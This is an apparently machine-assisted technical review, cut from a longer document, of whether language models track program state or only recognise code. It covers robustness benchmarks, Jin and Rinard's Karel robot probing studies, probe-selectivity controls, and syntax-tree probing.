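GPT-5.2 looks like the clearest case of fragility, but its score on the original benchmark may be inflated. When Spiess and colleagues added a few sentences to the prompt asking for attention to types and to errors that stop the program, its accuracy on the original programs and inputs fell from 99.1% to 76.2%. New names, new structures and new inputs also lowered it to between 75% and 80%, which suggests that the 99% is the unusual figure. The published benchmark may have been in the model's training data. Spiess and colleagues do not propose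 this. They suspect that GPT-5 Nano is more robust because compression during its development reduced overfitting. If GPT-5.2 did memorise the benchmark, that would be the crudest form of recognition, but it would explain only the benchmark results. The model still gave the exact output about three times in four on versions that it is unlikely to have memorised.

Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to explain as recognition. It kept at least 95% accuracy under every change, and it was right on all ten new inputs for 97% of the programs. If it recognises code despite new names, structure and inputs, it must be responding to something close to what the code does.

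Other studies find that models use wording that has no effect on execution. *CodeCrash* (Lam, 2025) tested seventeen models on 1,279 questions from the same two benchmarks and found that misleading text in the code lowered scores by over 11 points, compared with over 14 for combined structural edits. *When Names Disappear* (2025) argued that removing informative names should make a program harder to summarise but should not make its output harder to predict, yet found that output prediction also got worse.

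There is little evidence on models released in 2026. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (2026) includes GPT-5.6 in a test on programs for graphics processors. Renaming did not consistently change accuracy across models and prompting methods. The models predicted how many arithmetic operations a program performs and how much memory it reads and writes, so the result is only indirect evidence of whether they can work out its output.

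### Other explanations for a drop

People who can execute code are also sensitive to its form. According to *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026), Nguyen and colleagues found that obfuscated code, which is rewritten to be hard to read, made people less accurate at predicting outputs and pushed them from memory towards slower analysis. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and Maurer, 2025) compared programmers' brain responses to confusing code with a language model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the model finds a text. The two rose at the same places and by related amounts. Defenders of the recognition view can fairly reply that the programmers are partly recognising code too, but then sensitivity to form does not show that a reader cannot execute code.

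An imperfect simulator would also make more mistakes when an edit adds work. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared models and people on increasingly obfuscated code. The heavier levels use control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into pieces and adds a dispatcher that decides which piece runs next, so anyone executing the program has to track the dispatcher as well as the original variables. Accuracy generally declined with obfuscation, and the study attributes the failures at the heavier levels to difficulty in reconstructing the execution state, which would be a failure of simulation. Several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, did best on mildly renamed code, which would be unexpected if models simply relied on names.

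Even renaming variables makes the task slightly harder for a network that does track state, because a random name such as `uoWIfiQc` splits into several tokens and the network has to match all of them each time the variable appears. The asymmetry between `>` and `<=` has a similar explanation, since a network that learned each operator's rule from examples would learn the rarer operator's rule less well.

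Models sometimes give wrong answers because the prompt doesn't make the task clear. When Spiess and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 inputs that made programs crash, with a prompt that did not mention errors, it predicted the right error in only 15% of cases. After they added an instruction and one example, it predicted 81% correctly.

Accuracy also shows only whether the final answer is correct, not which stage of the computation went wrong, as Chen and colleagues point out. They find that matched loops and unrolled loops diverge only after a probe can already decode the answer.

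### Telling a poor simulator from a good recogniser

Meaning-preserving edits are a limited test because the familiar answer is also the correct one. A model that still recognises the edited program gets it right, and a wrong answer shows only that something failed. Wrong answers are more informative after an edit that changes the program's meaning, because the familiar and correct answers then differ. If the update in the summing loop becomes `total = n - total`, the correct answer for `[3, 5, 6]` is 4. A recogniser should still answer 14, whereas a simulator that stops one pass early would answer 2. StarCoder's mistake on the triangle program is the kind a recogniser makes, because the model had to write the branch itself and the familiar continuation was wrong.

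The length of the run gives a second test. If a loop repeatedly adds 2 to `x`, a model that recognises the pattern needs only one multiplication, whether the loop runs five times or fifty. A model that simulates each pass has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run, so its accuracy should fall steadily as the count rises. Spiess and colleagues collected similar data by counting the decisions in each run, meaning every loop check and condition that Python evaluates. Averaged over all fourteen models, accuracy fell from 59% with at most one decision to 34% with more than 27. This is only weak evidence for simulation with errors, because accuracy stayed between 45% and 48% from four decisions to fifteen, the longer runs came from different programs, and long runs often go with long inputs, which are also harder for a recogniser. Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite trend, but it made too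 few mistakes to support a firm conclusion.

The most direct test is to look for intermediate values, such as a loop's running total, which a model that only recognises the code may never compute. Asking the model to write down the total after each pass doesn't show whether it computes the total when it answers immediately, because it may step through the program only when told to. When it answers immediately, any intermediate values can only be in its hidden states.

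## The view that models learn to track program state: the robot-navigation experiments

Jin and Rinard built their own training corpus of programs that steer a robot, so they could leave the intermediate program states out of the text and then look for them in the model's hidden states. *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023) described a first version with very short programs. Some had only one operation, so the text directly showed what that operation does. Their 2024 paper repeated the study with longer programs and more powerful probes, and it is the main evidence for the view that models learn to track program state because doing so helps them predict the next token.

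### A robot on a grid

Karel is a programming language for beginners that was developed at Stanford University in the 1970s and is still taught there. Since 2017, it has also been a standard benchmark for program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from descriptions of what they should do. A Karel program moves a robot around a grid, which in this study is 8 by 8 spaces. Each space can be empty or hold an obstacle, up to ten markers, or the robot, which appears as an arrow pointing the way it faces.

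Jin and Rinard kept five of the language's operations:

- `move` advances the robot by one space, or does nothing if an obstacle is in the way.
- `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn the robot by 90 degrees.
- `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove one marker on the robot's space, and do nothing if it already has ten markers or none.

They removed loops and conditionals, which leaves only straight-line programs.

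The 2024 corpus has 500,000 programs of 6 to 10 operations, each operation picked at random. For every program, Jin and Rinard generated five random input grids and ran the program on each to get five output grids. A training example consists of these five pairs of grids followed by the program. They wrote each grid as text row by row, with one token per cell, so a grid takes 64 tokens and the program is a small part of the example.

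Random programs contain no idioms, and Karel has no variable names that could hint at a result. This removes most of the shortcuts that the recognition view relies on. About 12 million programs of 6 to 10 operations are possible, and the corpus can contain at most 4% of them. But only 15,625 programs have six operations, and about a fifth of the corpus is that length, so the model must have seen nearly all of the six-operation programs, though with other grids.

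### Three operations and the states between them

Suppose the robot stands in the second column of the third row, facing east, and runs `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. The top left corner of the grid, with `#` for an obstacle and dots for empty spaces, looks like this before and after:

```
before         after
. . . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .
. > . . .      . . . . .
. . . . .      . . v . .
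. . # . .      . . # . .
```

The table gives the state after each operation, using the three features that Jin and Rinard later probe for.

| Operation | Position | Facing | Obstacle ahead | In the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | column 2, row 3 | east | no | yes, as the input grid |
| `move` | column 3, row 3 | east | no | no |
| `turnRight` | column 3, row 3 | south | no | no |
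| `move` | column 3, row 4 | south | yes | yes, as the output grid |

The two middle states exist only while the program runs, like the 8 in the summing program. A real training program has between five and nine such states for each of its five input grids. Every training program has at least six operations, so the corpus never shows the effect of one `turnRight` by itself, and a learner has to infer it from the operations' combined result.

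The example also shows how tracking could help prediction. After `move` and `turnRight`, the robot faces south in row 3, and the output grid has it facing south in row 4. A network that has computed the robot's state could use it to predict `move`, which would produce the output grid. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), a follow-up on the same robot world, gives essentially this argument for why a model might come to represent states that it is never shown.

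### From babbling to correct programs

The model is a transformer with the architecture of CodeGen, an existing family of code models. Jin and Rinard started from random parameters and trained it only to predict the next token. Training covered 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the corpus, and took about eight days on one graphics processor.

In each test, the model received five new pairs of input and output grids and wrote a program, always choosing the token it rated most probable. A program counted as correct if it turned every input grid into its output grid, even if it differed from the program that had produced the grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

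The model went through three phases during training. In the first, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, it produced a small number of repetitive programs. In the second, it acquired syntax and wrote more varied programs that looked like solutions but mostly didn't work. It wrote correct programs at a high rate only in the third phase.

The finished model's programs were on average shorter than the ones that had produced the grids, so it was not simply imitating its corpus. Random programs waste operations, for example by turning right and then left again, and the model often found a shorter program with the same effect. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that always taking the most probable token may explain part of this. But the programs became more accurate as their length moved away from that of the training programs, which is hard to explain if the model only reproduced surface statistics.

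Writing correct programs does not prove that a model tracks program state. The model could compare the input and output grids, plan a complete route at the start, and write it out without updating the robot's position along the way.

### What the probes can decode

Jin and Rinard saved the model's hidden states at every operation it wrote and averaged them over all layers. They ran the program on the five input grids and recorded the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was ahead. They then trained probes to predict these features from the averaged hidden states.

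Their summary measure, semantic content, is the geometric mean of the probe's accuracy on the three features (the cube root of their product). Low accuracy on one feature lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. After the first operation of a program, for instance, the linear probe was right about position 85.0% of the time, obstacles 73.7% and direction 46.7%, which gives a geometric mean of 66.4% and an ordinary average of 68.5%.

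Besides the linear probe, Jin and Rinard used small neural networks with one and two extra layers, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. The table shows semantic content at the end of training for the current state and states before and after it. The last row is a baseline that always predicts that the current state will not change.

| Probe | One operation earlier | Current state | One operation ahead | Two operations ahead |
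|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4 | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One extra layer | 83.6 | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two extra layers | 85.6 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Repeat the current state | | | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Semantic content for the current state rose together with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between the two explained 90% of the variation with the linear probe, 89% with one extra layer and 82% with two. However, the p-values that Jin and Rinard report correspond to only about nine measurements, all from one training run in which both quantities rose. Other abilities that improved in the same period would show a similar correlation, so the correlation can't establish that tracking the state made the programs correct.

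The linear probe recovers the program state only moderately well, so much of the information can't be read out linearly. A more powerful probe recovers more from the hidden states, but it might do so by finding a syntactic record there and executing the operations itself. Jin and Rinard test this possibility by training new probes on altered meanings of the operations.

The model might also remember states instead of computing them. A state reached after six operations may match an output grid from training, but no training program stopped after one to five operations. Jin and Rinard therefore compared the probes' scores after different numbers of operations. The two-layer probe's accuracy on position was 93.3% after one operation, 74.9% after five and 62.9% after eight. One would expect this steady decline if the model executed each step and sometimes made a mistake. But the linear probe's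 accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, the length of the shortest training programs. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model recalls some training outputs as well as executing programs, which seems a fair reading.

The probes test only part of the program state. None of them predicts how many markers lie on a space, although markers are the only thing on the grid that the robot can change besides itself. `putMarker` and `pickMarker` don't change any of the three probed features, so a probe could ignore both operations. Predicting obstacles is also a fairly weak test, because a probe that always answers "no obstacle" does well when grids are mostly open. Accuracy on obstacles stayed between about 73% and 80% for every probe and every number of operations.

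### Does the model encode states it has not reached?

Jin and Rinard's most ambitious claim is that the hidden states contain information about what the model will write. The table supports this claim less than the correlation with correct programs might suggest. The baseline beats every probe one operation ahead, with a score of 83.9. Two operations ahead, only the two-layer probe beats the baseline, by 77.3 to 75.6.

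The baseline is strong because most operations change little. A marker operation leaves all three features alone, a turn leaves the position alone and a move leaves the direction alone. The baseline also starts from the true current state, whereas a probe has to recover that state first. If the two-layer probe recovered it with its score of 82.3 and then simply repeated it, it should score roughly 82.3% of the baseline's figure, or about 69 one operation ahead and 62 two operations ahead. This estimate is crude because some wrong guesses would turn out right by luck, but the actual scores of 79.2 and 77.3 are well above it. Jin and Rinard similarly point out that the baseline's accuracy falls faster than the probe's for states further ahead.

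The 2023 version has a cleaner comparison, though only for direction. Jin and Rinard calculated that the best possible guess of the robot's future direction from its true current direction was right 62.2% of the time one operation ahead and 40.7% two ahead. When a linear probe had the current direction right, a probe for the future direction was right 68.4% of the time one operation ahead and 61.0% two ahead. So the hidden states seem to contain some information about the future beyond the current state.

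A probe that predicts future program states may be detecting something less than a plan. The prompt contains the output grids, which show where the robot has to end up. A probe that finds this final position and direction in the hidden states can predict late states well, whether or not the model has planned its next operations. In the 2023 corpus, programs averaged only 2.5 operations, so the state two operations ahead was often the final one.

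Jin and Rinard pair the hidden state from which the model picks an operation with the program state after that operation has run. The "current" state therefore depends on a token that the model has not yet read. This is not very surprising, since the model computes its choice of operation from those same hidden states, but it explains why the probes do better on the state one operation earlier, which depends only on operations that the model has read.

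Another experiment separates the effect of operations already in the model's input from that of operations it might predict. Jin and Rinard replaced every output grid with an empty one and gave the model the original random programs instead of having it generate its own. The model could no longer determine from its input where the robot should end up or which operation would come next. For the state after the last operation in the input, the two-layer probe still scored 82.5, compared with 85.6 in the main experiment. For the next three states, which all depend on operations not yet in the input, the scores fell to 63.8, 56.7 and 53.9.

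This result is probably the study's best support for the claim that the model follows a program as it reads it, because the model had no output grids and had never seen such input in training. It also suggests that most of the apparent foresight depends on the output grids and on the model choosing the operations itself. The objection that the probe may execute a record of the operations still stands, and it is stronger for a two-layer probe than for a linear one.

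In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard criticise their earlier design. The model had written the programs with both the input and output grids in view, so the hidden states could reveal how the operations work without any tracking. They changed the test to random programs of 1 to 15 operations and replaced the output grid with a copy of the input grid. The probes' accuracy was much lower, at about 48% to 52% with one extra layer and 51% to 58% with two. By their control, 4 to 15 percentage points of this accuracy came from what the model had learned. The new test also included programs longer than any in training, which could also explain the lower scores.

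### What this answers in the argument from text alone

Bender and Koller's concession about unit tests covered only learners specially equipped to interpret them. If the probes read states that the model computed, the Karel model is a counterexample to that condition. Its pairs of grids work like unit tests, and Jin and Rinard used an ordinary transformer without telling it which tokens were tests or how to use them. They point out that the theorem on assertions doesn't apply, because Karel doesn't meet its assumptions.

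The study does not address the stricter version of the argument, about code without any results. It also won't persuade someone who defines meaning as a link to the world outside language, since the grids are text too. But Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as its function from inputs to outputs. By that standard, a model that writes a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids has learned a good deal of what Karel programs mean.

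Because Jin and Rinard averaged the hidden states over layers, their results can't show which layers compute information such as the robot's direction and which layers use it. The most important gap is that they never changed a hidden state to see whether the model would write a different program. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard said that the results are consistent with a model that uses its internal picture of the grid to solve the puzzles, but that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question". In the same article, Jin acknowledged that the language is very simple and the model relatively small.

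### Later work on richer languages and on causal tests

Nobody appears to have directly repeated the Karel study with loops and branches, the obvious next step. Before training a probe on programs with loops, researchers would have to decide which of several program states each hidden state should match.

In the nearest attempt with a richer language, *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to execute programs in MicroPy, a simplified language that can still express any computation. The model learned from randomly generated programs and then correctly ran programs that people had written, including binary addition and multiplication. But Xu and colleagues trained it to write out the small steps of each execution, so its training text included the intermediate states. This shows that a small transformer can learn the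 rules of a much richer language when trained on the states, whereas Jin and Rinard asked whether a model works out states that are absent from its training text.

Another result suggests that the kind of state tracking found in the Karel experiments may not be general. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studies a transformer trained from scratch on programs made of variable assignments. The researchers placed linear probes at the end of each line, where the program state changes, and expected to find the values of all variables. Even at the best layer, the probes recovered the assigned variable's value only 30.87% of the time and the complete state only 8.90% of the time. The model still did the task well, and interventions on its hidden states changed its answers as predicted. The researchers conclude that it follows only the assignments that matter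 for the answer, passing information between tokens by attention.

The two findings are compatible. A Karel model needs the robot's position and direction for almost every operation it writes, whereas a model that only has to give the final value of one variable gains nothing from keeping the others up to date. A probe for the complete state would then fail even if the model works through the relevant part of the program. The linear probe was also the weakest of the three in the Karel study, so the probes may explain part of the difference.

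A transformer trained on taxi routes has since passed the kind of causal test that the Karel study lacks. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), researchers gave the model a starting point, a destination and a first move that brought the taxi to an intersection. They then edited the hidden state at one layer, subtracting the vector encoding that intersection and adding the vector for another, from which a different move leads to the destination. In 93.0% of 200 test scenes, the model chose the right move for the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of scenes when the researchers used vectors for random intersections.

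Researchers could run a similar experiment with Karel. After `move` and `turnRight` in the worked example, the robot faces south and the correct next operation is `move`. If researchers changed the encoded direction back to east, a model that uses this information should write `turnRight` again. They would have to make a matching change for all five input grids, since the model writes one program that must work for all of them.

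## Does the probe read the state or work it out itself?

Jin and Rinard trained their probes on 100,000 program traces labelled with the correct states, so each probe could have learned Karel's rules itself. Suppose that after `move` and `turnRight`, the hidden state contains only the robot's starting position and direction and the names of the two operations. Jin and Rinard call this a syntactic record, a list of the inputs and program tokens so far. It does not include the robot's new direction, south. But a probe that has seen enough examples can learn that `turnRight` changes east to south, and will then give the right answer. Its accuracy would show that the probe had learned Karel's rules from labelled examples, but not that the language model had learned them.

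Attention carries information about earlier tokens forward, so the hidden states almost certainly contain some record of the program. Researchers disagree about whether they contain anything beyond that record.

### Stronger probes and random labels

A linear probe can do little of the execution itself. Suppose one number in the hidden state counts the robot's right turns minus its left turns. A robot that starts facing north faces north at counts of 0 and 4 but south at 2. A linear classifier given only this number cannot classify all three correctly, because it assigns each direction to a single unbroken range of numbers. A probe with one extra layer can, so it could succeed even if the hidden state contained just the count.

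Using only linear probes isn't a safe solution, since a network may encode the direction in a form that a linear probe can't find. Researchers disagree about which risk is worse. Nor does it help to ask how much information the hidden states contain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which splits a probe's average loss into three parts:

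```
loss = H(state) − I(state; hidden state) + probe's own error
```

H is our uncertainty about the program state before we observe the hidden state, and I is how much the hidden state reduces that uncertainty. A complete record of the inputs and operations determines the program state, so I is at its maximum whether the hidden state contains the program state itself or only that record. The two cases differ only in how much the probe has to compute.

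Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, which the word kept wherever it appeared. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. They call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. Adding one layer to the probe barely changed its accuracy on real parts of speech (97.3%) but raised its accuracy on random tags to 92.8%, which shows that the larger probe was much better at memorising.

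Later work found problems with random tags even for ordinary language. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for that task would simply memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way.

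For programs, random labels fail as a control for a more basic reason. A probe that executes a record of the program's syntax applies a few fixed rules, and random labels follow no rules. It would do well on true program states and badly on random ones, so its selectivity would be high even though it did all the interpreting itself. Jin and Rinard needed a control whose labels follow rules a probe could learn, but not the rules of the language the model was trained on.

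### Changing what the operations mean

They gave Karel's operations new meanings and ran the same programs on the same input grids, which produced a new program state after every operation. Then they trained new probes to predict these states from the hidden states they had already saved, and compared the scores with those of the original probes. If the hidden states contain only a syntactic record, a new probe should be able to learn the new rules as easily as the first probe learned the original ones.

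They imposed two restrictions. The new meanings had to come from the existing language, so no operation could become something like a diagonal jump, and the operations still had to run one after another in the same order. They tested two sets of meanings:

| Operation in the text | "Flip" meaning | "Adversarial" meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `move` | `move` | `turnLeft` |
| `turnRight` | `turnLeft` | `move` |
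| `turnLeft` | `turnRight` | `turnRight` |
| `putMarker` | `putMarker` | `turnLeft` |
| `pickMarker` | `pickMarker` | `turnRight` |

In the earlier example, the robot starts in column 2 of row 3, facing east, and the program is `move`, `turnRight`, `move`. The same three words now lead to three different places:

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | column 3, row 3, east | column 3, row 3, east | column 2, row 3, north |
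| `turnRight` | column 3, row 3, south | column 3, row 3, north | column 2, row 2, north |
| `move` | column 3, row 4, south | column 3, row 2, north | column 2, row 2, west |

Only the original meanings leave the robot with an obstacle directly ahead. A probe with the starting state and the three operation names can work out any of the columns. A probe with only the original final state, in row 4 facing south, could perhaps recover the flip state by reflecting the robot's path, but it could not recover the adversarial one. For example, under the original meanings, adding `putMarker` as a fourth operation would change none of the three features that Jin and Rinard probe, but under the adversarial meanings it would turn the robot from west to south.

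The next table gives semantic content for the current state, with the drop from the original meanings in brackets.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 (5.9) | 53.1 (10.1) |
| One extra layer | 79.1 | 76.7 (2.3) | 66.7 (12.4) |
| Two extra layers | 82.3 | 80.6 (1.7) | 76.1 (6.2) |

### How much of the score is the probe's work?

Every probe did worse under both sets of new meanings, which we would not expect if the model recorded only syntax. The timing also supports Jin and Rinard. The drops were about zero in the middle phase of training, when the model wrote varied programs that mostly failed, and grew in the last phase, as the programs became correct. The probes had the same design throughout, so their own ability to learn rules cannot explain the change.

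The p-values for the drops, like those for the original scores, come from a single training run. For the current state, the two-layer probe's drop under the adversarial meanings does not correlate significantly with the share of correct programs (p = 0.17).

A bigger problem is that the two-layer probe still did well on adversarial states. It scored 76.1 on them, and 82.5 on the adversarial state one operation earlier, compared with 85.6 for the original. The original state doesn't determine the adversarial one, so the hidden states must contain something close to a full record of the operations, and the probe can execute those operations under rules the language model never encountered. Presumably it can do the same under Karel's own rules.

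When Jin and Rinard hid the output grids, all three probes scored about 48 on adversarial states two operations ahead, which is probably close to the score of a probe with very little useful information. Measured from 48, the two-layer probe gained 34 points under the original meanings and 28 under the adversarial ones. This rough calculation suggests that less than a fifth of its gain depended on using the original meanings.

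But the drop may understate the language model's contribution. If the hidden states contain the original program state, a strong probe can translate part of it into the new meanings, which makes the drop smaller. Still, the full 82.3 can't be credited to the model. This is less of a problem for the linear probe, which can do less by itself, but its score was only 63.2 to begin with.

### Are the new meanings equally easy to learn?

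The comparison assumes that all the meanings are equally easy for a probe working from a record, which is doubtful for the adversarial meanings. Three of the five operations leave the robot's direction unchanged under the original meanings, but only one does under the adversarial meanings. A probe therefore has to track more changes of direction under the adversarial meanings, and this alone could lower its score.

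The results for separate features fit this explanation. With the output grids hidden, the linear probe's accuracy after two operations was lower under the adversarial meanings by 25.4 points on direction, 3.6 on position and 1.0 on obstacles. After five operations, it was 16.1 points lower on direction and 4.5 lower on position, but 0.1 points higher on obstacles. Most of the drop was in direction, the feature that the new meanings had made harder. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard make the same criticism of a very similar set of meanings from their own 2023 paper, which had also changed the marker operations into turns.

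The flip meanings avoid this problem, because exchanging left and right produces a mirror image of the same world, which is no harder to learn. But in the main experiment a probe can use the output grids, which come from the original meanings. In the worked example, these grids make the original final state in row 4 easier to predict and the flipped state in row 2 harder to predict, whether or not the model tracks the program's state.

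With the output grids hidden, the flip drops for the current state fell from 5.9, 2.3 and 1.7 points to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which seriously weakens the evidence. Jin and Rinard can reply that the flip control is very demanding, since a probe can often get the flipped state by reflecting the original one, and that the model had never seen empty output grids in training. Both objections are reasonable, but they mean the fairer of the two controls can hardly detect state tracking even if it is there.

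### Probing as a question about causes

*Latent Causal Probing* is partly an attempt to fix this. It describes the experiment with a structural causal model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the paper's introductory example, rain can make people take an umbrella either directly, because they see the rain, or through the weather forecast. To find out how much of the effect goes through the forecast, we can ask what people would do if it rained but the forecast was for sun.

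In a probing experiment, the rules of the language affect the probe's accuracy by three routes: they shape the text on which the language model trains, the labels on which the probe trains, and the labels on which researchers test the probe. Only the effect through the language model's training matters here. Let acc(A, B) be the probe's accuracy when the language model has trained on text produced by rules A, and researchers train and test the probe on states produced by rules B. With M for the real rules and M′ for altered ones, the quantity of interest is

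```
effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)
```

Measuring this directly would mean training a second language model in the altered world, which is too expensive for large models. Jin and Rinard's shortcut is to train a second probe instead, as in the earlier experiment, and calculate acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). They prove that a positive result implies a positive effect if the altered rules satisfy two conditions:

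```
acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)
acc(M, M′)  ≥ acc(M′, M)
```

The first condition requires the altered world to be at least as easy as the real one when the language model and the probe belong to the same world. The second requires the same when they belong to different worlds. By the second condition, acc(M′, M) is no larger than acc(M, M′), so the effect, acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), is at least as large as the measured drop, acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′). By the first condition, the measured drop is also a lower limit on the effect when the two worlds are swapped.

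To satisfy the conditions, Jin and Rinard kept the marker operations and changed only the other three: `turnRight` meant `turnLeft`, `turnLeft` meant `move`, and `move` meant `turnRight`. The random programs use all operations equally often, so the altered world is the original with some names exchanged, and the two are equally hard to learn. The drops of 4 to 15 points described earlier come from testing these rules without output grids, and they are better evidence than the drops in the main experiment.

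The corrected control also reverses the ranking of the results. With two extra layers, the probe was about 58% accurate on states after 1 to 5 or 11 to 15 operations, which no training example had shown as an output, and about 51% accurate on states after 6 to 10. But only about 7 points of the first figure depended on the model having learned the real rules, compared with about 15 points of the second. Jin and Rinard also trained probes on one of these groups of states and tested them on the other. Accuracy still dropped under the control, so what the probes found was not specific to one program length.

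The results depend heavily on which rules are altered. Exchanging only `move` and `turnLeft` gave nearly the same drops as the three-way change, but exchanging `turnRight` and `turnLeft`, which is the flip again, gave drops scattered around zero. Jin and Rinard attribute the near-zero drops to the similarity between the original and mirrored states. They argue, and their theorem implies, that one positive result from a valid control is enough and that a null result proves nothing.

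Even so, a positive effect doesn't establish that the model tracks the program state. A model could learn from its training text that `turnRight` and `turnLeft` are opposites and that `move` is a different kind of operation, and encode each token accordingly. The hidden states would then record the program in a form that makes the real rules easier for a probe to apply than reshuffled ones. Reversing left and right would affect the probe little, since the two would still be opposites. This would produce the pattern seen in the experiments, a clear drop for most changes to the rules and almost none for the flip, without the model working out where the robot is.

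The method also requires researchers to know what the training text would have looked like under different rules. They can generate that text for Karel, but nobody can rewrite the Python on GitHub as programmers would have written it if `+` meant subtraction.

### Later critiques and controls

Changing hidden states instead of reading them doesn't automatically remove the difficulty. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers look for a function that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables, change one variable, translate back, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, this function can match any network to any algorithm if it is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated. One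 assumption is that different inputs always give different hidden states, so the hidden states contain a complete record of the input, much as in the objection to probes.

They confirmed this on language models with random parameters, which cannot do any task. With complicated enough functions, these models passed the test perfectly on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name. As training progressed, simpler functions were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the most informative measurement is how simple a function can be and still succeed, which is close to what Jin and Rinard's three probes compare. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), which proposes a definition of a "world model", also restricts the function to a simple set fixed in advance, and adds interventions as a check.

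A simple probe can still mislead. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) trained a transformer to find a given digit of a number N in a given base B. The obvious way to get the second digit from the right of 472 in base 10 is to divide by 10, drop the fraction to get 47, and take its last digit, 7. Linear probes found the intermediate quantities, such as 47, at plausible places in the network, but interventions showed that the network didn't pass them on to produce its answer. Information about the number, the base and the digit's position reached the output largely by separate routes.

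Some recent studies compare probes with classifiers given only the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has trained on benchmark questions, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences in the text. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) compares its probes on code models with classifiers given the variable's name or the preceding code. For Karel, the equivalent would be to train the two-layer probe on the input grids and program tokens instead of hidden states. If it scored close to 82.3, the hidden states would have added little. Jin and Rinard report no such baseline. On real Python, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that probes for a variable's final value did about as well as a random choice among the values in the prompt.

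## Syntax trees, data flow, types and variable roles in models of ordinary code

Most probing studies of models trained on real code test for properties that a software tool can work out from a program's text. Such a tool can label almost any file on GitHub, including files that can't run because a library is missing. The labels describe a program's structure, how its variables depend on each other and what types of values it handles, but not the values themselves.

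### What a short function reveals before it runs

The summing function shows what these properties are:

```python
def add_up(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        total = total + n
    return total
```

A syntax tree records how the parts of a program nest inside one another. Leaving out punctuation, the tree for this function is:

```
function add_up
├── parameter nums
└── body
    ├── assignment: total = 0
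    ├── loop: n in nums
    │   └── assignment
    │       ├── total
    │       └── addition
    │           ├── total
    │           └── n
    └── return total
```

A data-flow edge connects a place where the program uses a variable to a place where its value may have come from. The `total` in the last line gets its value from the fourth line, or from the second if the list is empty, so it has two edges. An inferred type is the kind of value a variable must hold, worked out from the code when the programmer has not declared it. `total` starts as a whole number, and `nums` must be something a loop can go through, with numbers as its items, because Python can't add a string to 0.

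The syntax tree is the easiest of these to recover from the source text, because a parser can build it from keywords, brackets and indentation using only the grammar. Matching names is a good first guess at data flow, but it can fail. If a programmer adds `total = 0` just before the `return`, the edge from the fourth line disappears, although the names are unchanged. The literal `0` shows the type of `total`. The type of `nums` is harder to determine, unless a reader guesses from the name that it is a list of numbers.

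Programmers call such properties static, meaning that a tool can compute them without running the program. They are the same for every input, whereas runtime properties, such as the value of `total` after the second pass, can differ between runs.

### How a probe rebuilds a syntax tree

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tested whether a probe can recover complete syntax trees from hidden states. A probe outputs numbers, so they first needed a way to write a tree as numbers. They assign one number to each gap between neighbouring tokens, namely the height of the smallest subtree that contains both. Their method allows each node only two branches, so it treats the product `total * 2` as `total` joined to the pair `* 2`. For the expression `total * 2 + n`, this gives:

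| Gap between | Height |
|---|---|
| `total` and `*` | 2 |
| `*` and `2` | 1 |
| `2` and `+` | 3 |
| `+` and `n` | 1 |

To rebuild the tree, one cuts `total * 2 + n` at the gap with the largest number, which leaves `total * 2` and `+ n`, then cuts each piece the same way. For `total + 2 * n`, the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the first cut comes after `total` and the product stays together on the right. Only the ranking of the numbers matters. A second list gives the kind of node at each gap, such as a sum or an assignment, and marks the extra nodes that must be removed. A third list labels tokens that form a construct by themselves, such as `break`.

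The probe projects each token's hidden state, which has 768 numbers in these models, onto 128 dimensions. It estimates the gap as the squared distance between two neighbouring tokens in that space. It chooses the kind of node by comparing the difference between the two projected vectors with one learned vector for each kind. Training adjusts the projection to put the distances in the right order.

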